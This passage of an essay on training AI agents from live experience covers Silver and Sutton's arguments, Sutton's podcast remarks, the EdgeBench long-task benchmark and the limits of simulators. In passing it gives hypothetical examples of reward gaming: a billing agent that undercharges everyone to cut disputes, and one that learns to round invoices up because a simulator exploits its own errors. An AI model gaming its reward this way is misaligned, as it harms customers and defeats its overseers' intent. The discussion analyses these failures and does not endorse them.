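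That would measure transfer, but not whether reasoning can replace live experience. For that, half the agents in each group should also get notes from somebody who has talked to the users, including the accountant's rounding and the finance team's spreadsheet. Here are some invented results, showing the share of changes that customers accept:

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| No contest practice | 30% | 50% |
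| Contest practice | 40% | 70% |

In this example, contest practice helps with or without the notes. The notes add 20 points before practice and 30 points after it, because a better programmer can do more with the same information. If reasoning could replace contact with users, the notes should add less after practice. None of these transfer studies compared the benefit of such notes before and after practice.

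## Simulated and live experience as sources of training

In that imagined experiment, a person talks to the users and writes the notes. An agent could also collect such information itself, by acting and learning from the results. Silver and Sutton argue that most AI training will eventually work this way. Silver played a central part in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton developed many of the basic methods of reinforcement learning.

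### Rewards that measure consequences

Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up most of the human text that could improve a strong language model, and that more human text couldn't teach a model things that nobody knows yet. They say a fixed procedure for making artificial data helps only briefly, because an improving model soon outgrows it. They conclude that agents must generate their own data by interacting with an environment, since that data changes as the agent gets better.

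The essay's first example is AlphaProof, which generated a hundred million proofs by working with a proof checker. But most of the essay is about live experience, especially where rewards should come from.

Developers often reward a model for answers that people prefer. These people judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement". A grounded reward measures what happens after someone acts on the answer. For a cake recipe, it could come from someone who has baked and tasted the cake, rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe. A health assistant's reward might combine heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's might be exam results.

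People can therefore give either grounded or prejudged rewards. An accountant who sends back an invoice gives a grounded reward, while the maintainers who read patches for METR prejudged them.

A single grounded signal is easy to satisfy in the wrong way. For example, a billing agent rewarded for reducing disputed invoices can undercharge everyone. Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that combines many signals, such as disputes, late payments and revenue, into one reward. Users would occasionally say how satisfied they are, and training would adjust the second network accordingly, so a little human feedback could steer a lot of automatic learning. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want. It also works only if somebody notices the problem, and customers seldom complain about being undercharged.

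Silver and Sutton's best argument for live experience, in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", comes from the history of physics. An agent trained on human reasoning from a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in terms of gods, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's laws. To get to quantum mechanics, people had to run experiments and see their theories fail, and thinking harder about the old texts wouldn't have been enough.

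AlphaProof is not evidence for that argument, because a proof checker gives no feedback about the physical world. Silver and Sutton make two predictions in the essay. The first is that practice will take models beyond the human records they started from, and the contest and mathematics results of 2025 and 2026 fit it well. There is much less evidence for the second, that agents will learn in the same way from heart rates and sales figures. Silver and Sutton themselves say that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved from simulations with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many unclear ones.

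### Sutton on mathematics and the empirical world

Sutton distinguished mathematics from the empirical world more sharply in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*). Patel asked why developers couldn't extend the training that produced gold-medal mathematics to other fields. Sutton replied that finding a proof is "more like standard planning", but "The empirical world has to be learned." A program can compute what follows from a set of axioms, but customers' reactions to a new invoice layout are contingent information, and the program has to try the layout to discover them.

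Sutton also appealed to the "big world hypothesis" that the world is far too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. New employees become useful by learning their own small part of it, including what their particular colleagues like "as opposed to what average people like". The accountant's rounding is an example of this local knowledge.

He went further and said that language models are the wrong place to start. In his view, they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and they have no goal that would make one answer right and another wrong. Patel objected that human text gives a model sensible first attempts, some of which succeed and give it something to learn from. He added that people learn by imitation too. An Arctic hunter can't work out alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely, so he copies his elders.

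The evidence so far supports Patel's side of this exchange, since the leading contest and proof systems all began with human text. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad in principle. But he says researchers get locked into that approach and then lose to people whose methods make better use of computing power, which could still happen.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company based on these ideas. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion.

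The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes Silver's aim of an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of his investors, promise "No pre-training. No imitation" and an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it".

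These are the hopes of a founder and investors in his company. If everything worked, an agent trained in a world that somebody built could discover whatever follows from that world's rules. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles, but if programmers wrote the physics of its training world, it would find the laws they wrote. It might also invent a language, but as with self-play in Diplomacy, that language wouldn't be English unless the agent also learned from people.

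Kahn reports that three of the company's six new cofounders worked on AlphaStar. AlphaStar needed human replays to start training, so they know how hard it is to begin without human data. Many researchers disagree with Silver's bet altogether. According to The Decoder, some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still expect language models to advance much further.

### Two thousand outcomes a year

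In practice, there is very little live experience to train on. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a billing agent, each for a different customer, and it takes six months to learn whether a customer is happy with the result. If each copy then starts a new job, the company gets 2,000 outcomes a year.

| | AlphaGo Zero | 1,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for one result | Under five minutes | Six months |
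| Results per year at the same rate | About 600 million | 2,000 |
| Time to collect 4.9 million results | Three days | 2,450 years |
| Cost of a bad attempt | Computing time | A customer's money and trust |

More customers would produce more results but wouldn't shorten the wait for each one. With 2.45 million customers, the company would get 4.9 million outcomes a year, but if all the jobs started together, it could improve the agent and see the effect only twice a year. If the start dates were spread out, results would arrive every day, but each would reflect the agent as it was six months earlier.

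Small improvements are also hard to see. Suppose a fraction *p*₁ of customers are satisfied with the old agent and *p*₂ with the new one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of customers needed for each version is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 percent takes about 385 customers per version, so one round of 1,000 deployments is enough. Detecting an improvement from 50 to 52 percent takes about 9,800 per version, or nearly ten years of outcomes. AlphaZero became strong through a great many small improvements.

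When Patel asked how an agent could learn from rewards that arrive years late, Sutton gave two answers. One was that the agent learns from everything it observes, not just the reward. A billing agent would see every corrected invoice and every puzzled email, and could learn from them what its actions lead to. The other was a value function, which estimates the final outcome along the way. In the simplest case, the agent learns from the change in the estimate:

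$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the estimate before an action, *V*(*s*′) is the estimate afterwards, and *r* is any reward received in between. If the estimated chance that a customer will renew falls from 70 to 55 percent after a change to her invoices, δ is −0.15. The agent can learn from this drop within days, without waiting for the renewal date.

AlphaGo Zero learned to estimate results from millions of finished games. The billing company's agent might learn to make its estimates from records of customers who stayed or left, using the live experience of earlier employees in place of its own. Those records would be of little help in estimating the effects of mistakes that no employee had made.

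Two thousand outcomes are far too few to learn programming from, but enough to learn many contingent facts, such as how the accountant rounds. An agent that has already learned to program from human records and closed loops might therefore need live experience mainly for such facts, provided it can tell which questions to ask.

Silver and Sutton mention that slow results may be useful as a "natural brake" on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Trials of a new drug, for example, can't finish overnight. The brake wouldn't apply to mathematics or contest programming, where checking a solution takes seconds.

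### EdgeBench

Agents can also learn during a single job. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeBench*, a collection of tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, measured how much agents improve when they work on one problem for at least 12 hours. There are 134 tasks:

| Kind of task | Number |
|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 |
| Systems and software engineering | 36 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 19 |
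| Professional office work | 19 |
| Formal mathematics in Lean | 13 |
| Games and simulators | 8 |

The tasks are big. The recorded effort of human experts averages 57.2 hours and goes up to 320.

Each agent has two feedback loops. In the inner loop, it works in a sealed container, where it can run tests, simulators or a proof checker as often as it likes. In the outer loop, it submits its work to a second container, where a judge runs tests or applies grading criteria that the agent never sees, then returns a score or a diagnosis. The system also scores the work at fixed intervals without telling the agent the result.

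Five models attempted every task, with three runs each. Single runs were erratic, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. But when Zhu and colleagues averaged the best score so far over all 134 tasks, they got a smooth curve:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\mathrm{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

*S*(*t*) is the average score after *t* hours, out of 100. *S*_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, *t*_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how sudden the rise is. Claude Opus 4.8 did best. Taking a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 48 minutes and a β of 1, which are round numbers chosen here for illustration, gives values close to its published scores:

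| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Formula | 39.3 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.6 |

With these numbers, another 12 hours would add only about 1.7 points.

Zhu and colleagues derive the curve from a simple picture. Let *x* be the share of the reachable score that an agent already has. If every part it has solved helps with the parts it hasn't, then progress depends on both shares:

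$$\frac{dx}{d\log t}=\beta x(1-x)$$

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and it slows again near the end because little remains to be gained. The logarithm comes from a further assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching. They say the law can fail when a task has a strong bottleneck. The billing change would have one if everything depended on a fact that only the accountant knows.

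The fit is very close (an *R*² of at least 0.997 for every model), and a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within a point. I don't think this is strong evidence for the theory, because a best-so-far score can never fall, and an average of many such scores is bound to be fairly smooth. Three other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390.

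### Continued runs and restarts

A best score also rises if an agent just keeps guessing. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of giving Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best one counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1.

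So the agent did more than guess repeatedly. But a restart discards unfinished work as well as lessons, and nobody can write a very large program in two hours, however much they have learned. Giving each new attempt the notes from earlier attempts, but not the code, would show how much of the 6.9 points came from learning.

In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves from detector data, without internet access. It made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately, so the agent could see that its figures for the speed and separation of the two black holes were the weakest part. It worked on those for about an hour and raised their score from 64.2 to 89.0. Over the whole run, the overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

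Newer models seem to learn faster in this sense. On 18 tasks where all the models started at a similar level, the average gain in two hours rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this gain doubles roughly every three months. However, models with similar first scores may differ in what they already know, and one that knows more physics may improve more from the same feedback.

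Zhu and colleagues write that each task "simulates its own slice of the real world", which is more accurate than their description of all this as learning from "real-world environments". The scientific data and the large codebases are real, which makes them second-hand experience of the world. But the agent deals only with containers that a computer can reset, and in the office tasks a grading scheme replaces the client. In this report's terms, these are closed feedback loops, though unusually rich ones. The closest thing to live experience was probably the unreliable connection to the models. Service for GPT-5.4 got worse partway through the experiment, and the researchers count such interruptions as a fair part of the test.

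### Lessons in files and lessons in weights

The models' weights, the adjustable numbers in their networks, stayed fixed during these runs. An agent kept what it had learned in its files and in its context, the text that the model can take in at one time. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. But a new run starts with the same model, and the agent has nothing from the previous run unless somebody passes on the files.

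Sutton's statements differ on whether this counts as learning from experience. A footnote in the essay by Silver and Sutton allows an agent to adapt by any means, including in context, so the EdgeBench agents qualify. Sutton is stricter in a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. When the host points out that today's assistants store memories and learn in context, he replies that "their weights never change."

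A note in a file is good enough for the accountant's rounding, and in some ways better than a change to the weights, because people can read it, correct it and make sure it applies only to her invoices. A sense of which software designs will cause trouble in two years is harder to put in a note. Experienced programmers have this sense but can't write it all down, and a model might need a change to its weights to acquire it.

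Changing the weights of a model in use is risky with current methods, because training it on something new often makes it worse at what it learned earlier. Sutton told Patel that deep learning generalises badly in this way. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, and they say the problem is "totally curable".

If they succeed, 1,000 billing agents could pool what they learn, so that each customer's agent benefits from all the others. Sutton thinks this would save a lot of repeated learning, since every child has to learn about the world from scratch but a digital agent can be copied. He also warned Patel that knowledge from elsewhere could corrupt an agent. A milder version of that problem would arise if one accountant's way of rounding spread to every customer's invoices.

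### What a simulator leaves out

Developers can avoid waiting for live results by building a simulator, a program that imitates part of the world and responds at machine speed. This turns a live task into a closed loop. Silver and Sutton accept some simulators as a source of grounded rewards. For example, an agent looking for a stronger material could get its reward from simulated measurements.

Some kinds of work need more simulation than others. Go needs none, because a game on a computer is a real game of Go. Software is nearly as convenient, since a copy of a billing program behaves like the original, and only the customers, traffic and outside services have to be simulated. A robot needs a simulation of almost everything. Two simulated robots could practise football against each other, and self-play would give each an opponent of its own strength. But if the programmers had got the grip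 of the turf wrong, the robots could not discover the error by playing more simulated matches.

A simulator contains only what somebody observed or assumed and then programmed. Sutton calls it a "small world" in the Sequoia Capital interview. His examples of what it leaves out include the wear in a robot's motors and what other people are thinking. The host, Sonya Huang, replied that several newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads, apparently with success. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken. He assumed they had trained a car in simulation, found that it behaved differently on the road, corrected the simulator and repeated this several times.

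If he is right about that, the example supports both sides. Most of the practice took place in the simulator, which saved an enormous amount of driving, but the corrections came from driving on real roads, and engineers added them to the simulator by hand.

Javed would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. MuZero did this for board games, where it could compare its predictions with millions of real games. With fewer comparisons, errors remain, and they add up over a long plan. If each predicted step is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a 100-step plan is entirely right only 37 percent of the time.

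Errors in a simulator are worse than ordinary noise because training seeks them out. Write *J*(π) for how well a policy π really works. The simulator reports

$$\hat{J}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\varepsilon(\pi)$$

where ε(π) is its error for that policy. Training picks the policy with the highest reported value, and so tends to pick one with a large positive error. Suppose 1,000 policies are all equally good, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The one that looks best will look about 16 points better than it is, on average. With only ten policies to choose from, the exaggeration would be about 8 points. A longer search therefore makes the disappointment bigger. If simulated customers never check how their invoices round, a billing agent that earns more by rounding up will learn to do it every time.

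Robotics engineers often vary quantities such as friction and weight between simulated runs, so that a policy can't depend on one exact value. Like training an Overcooked program with many different partners, this covers only the differences that somebody thought of. A simulation would include a finance team whose spreadsheet breaks when a column moves only if its designers knew or guessed that such spreadsheets exist.

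Live results can be more useful for correcting a simulator than for training an agent directly. Suppose the billing simulator depends on ten unknown percentages, such as the share of customers who would dispute a change in rounding. If the company's 2,000 yearly outcomes gave it 200 observations of each, it could estimate each one with a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. The agent could then practise millions of times against reasonably realistic customers. The simulator would still omit any factor that nobody had thought to include, until enough customers complained about it for the company to notice.
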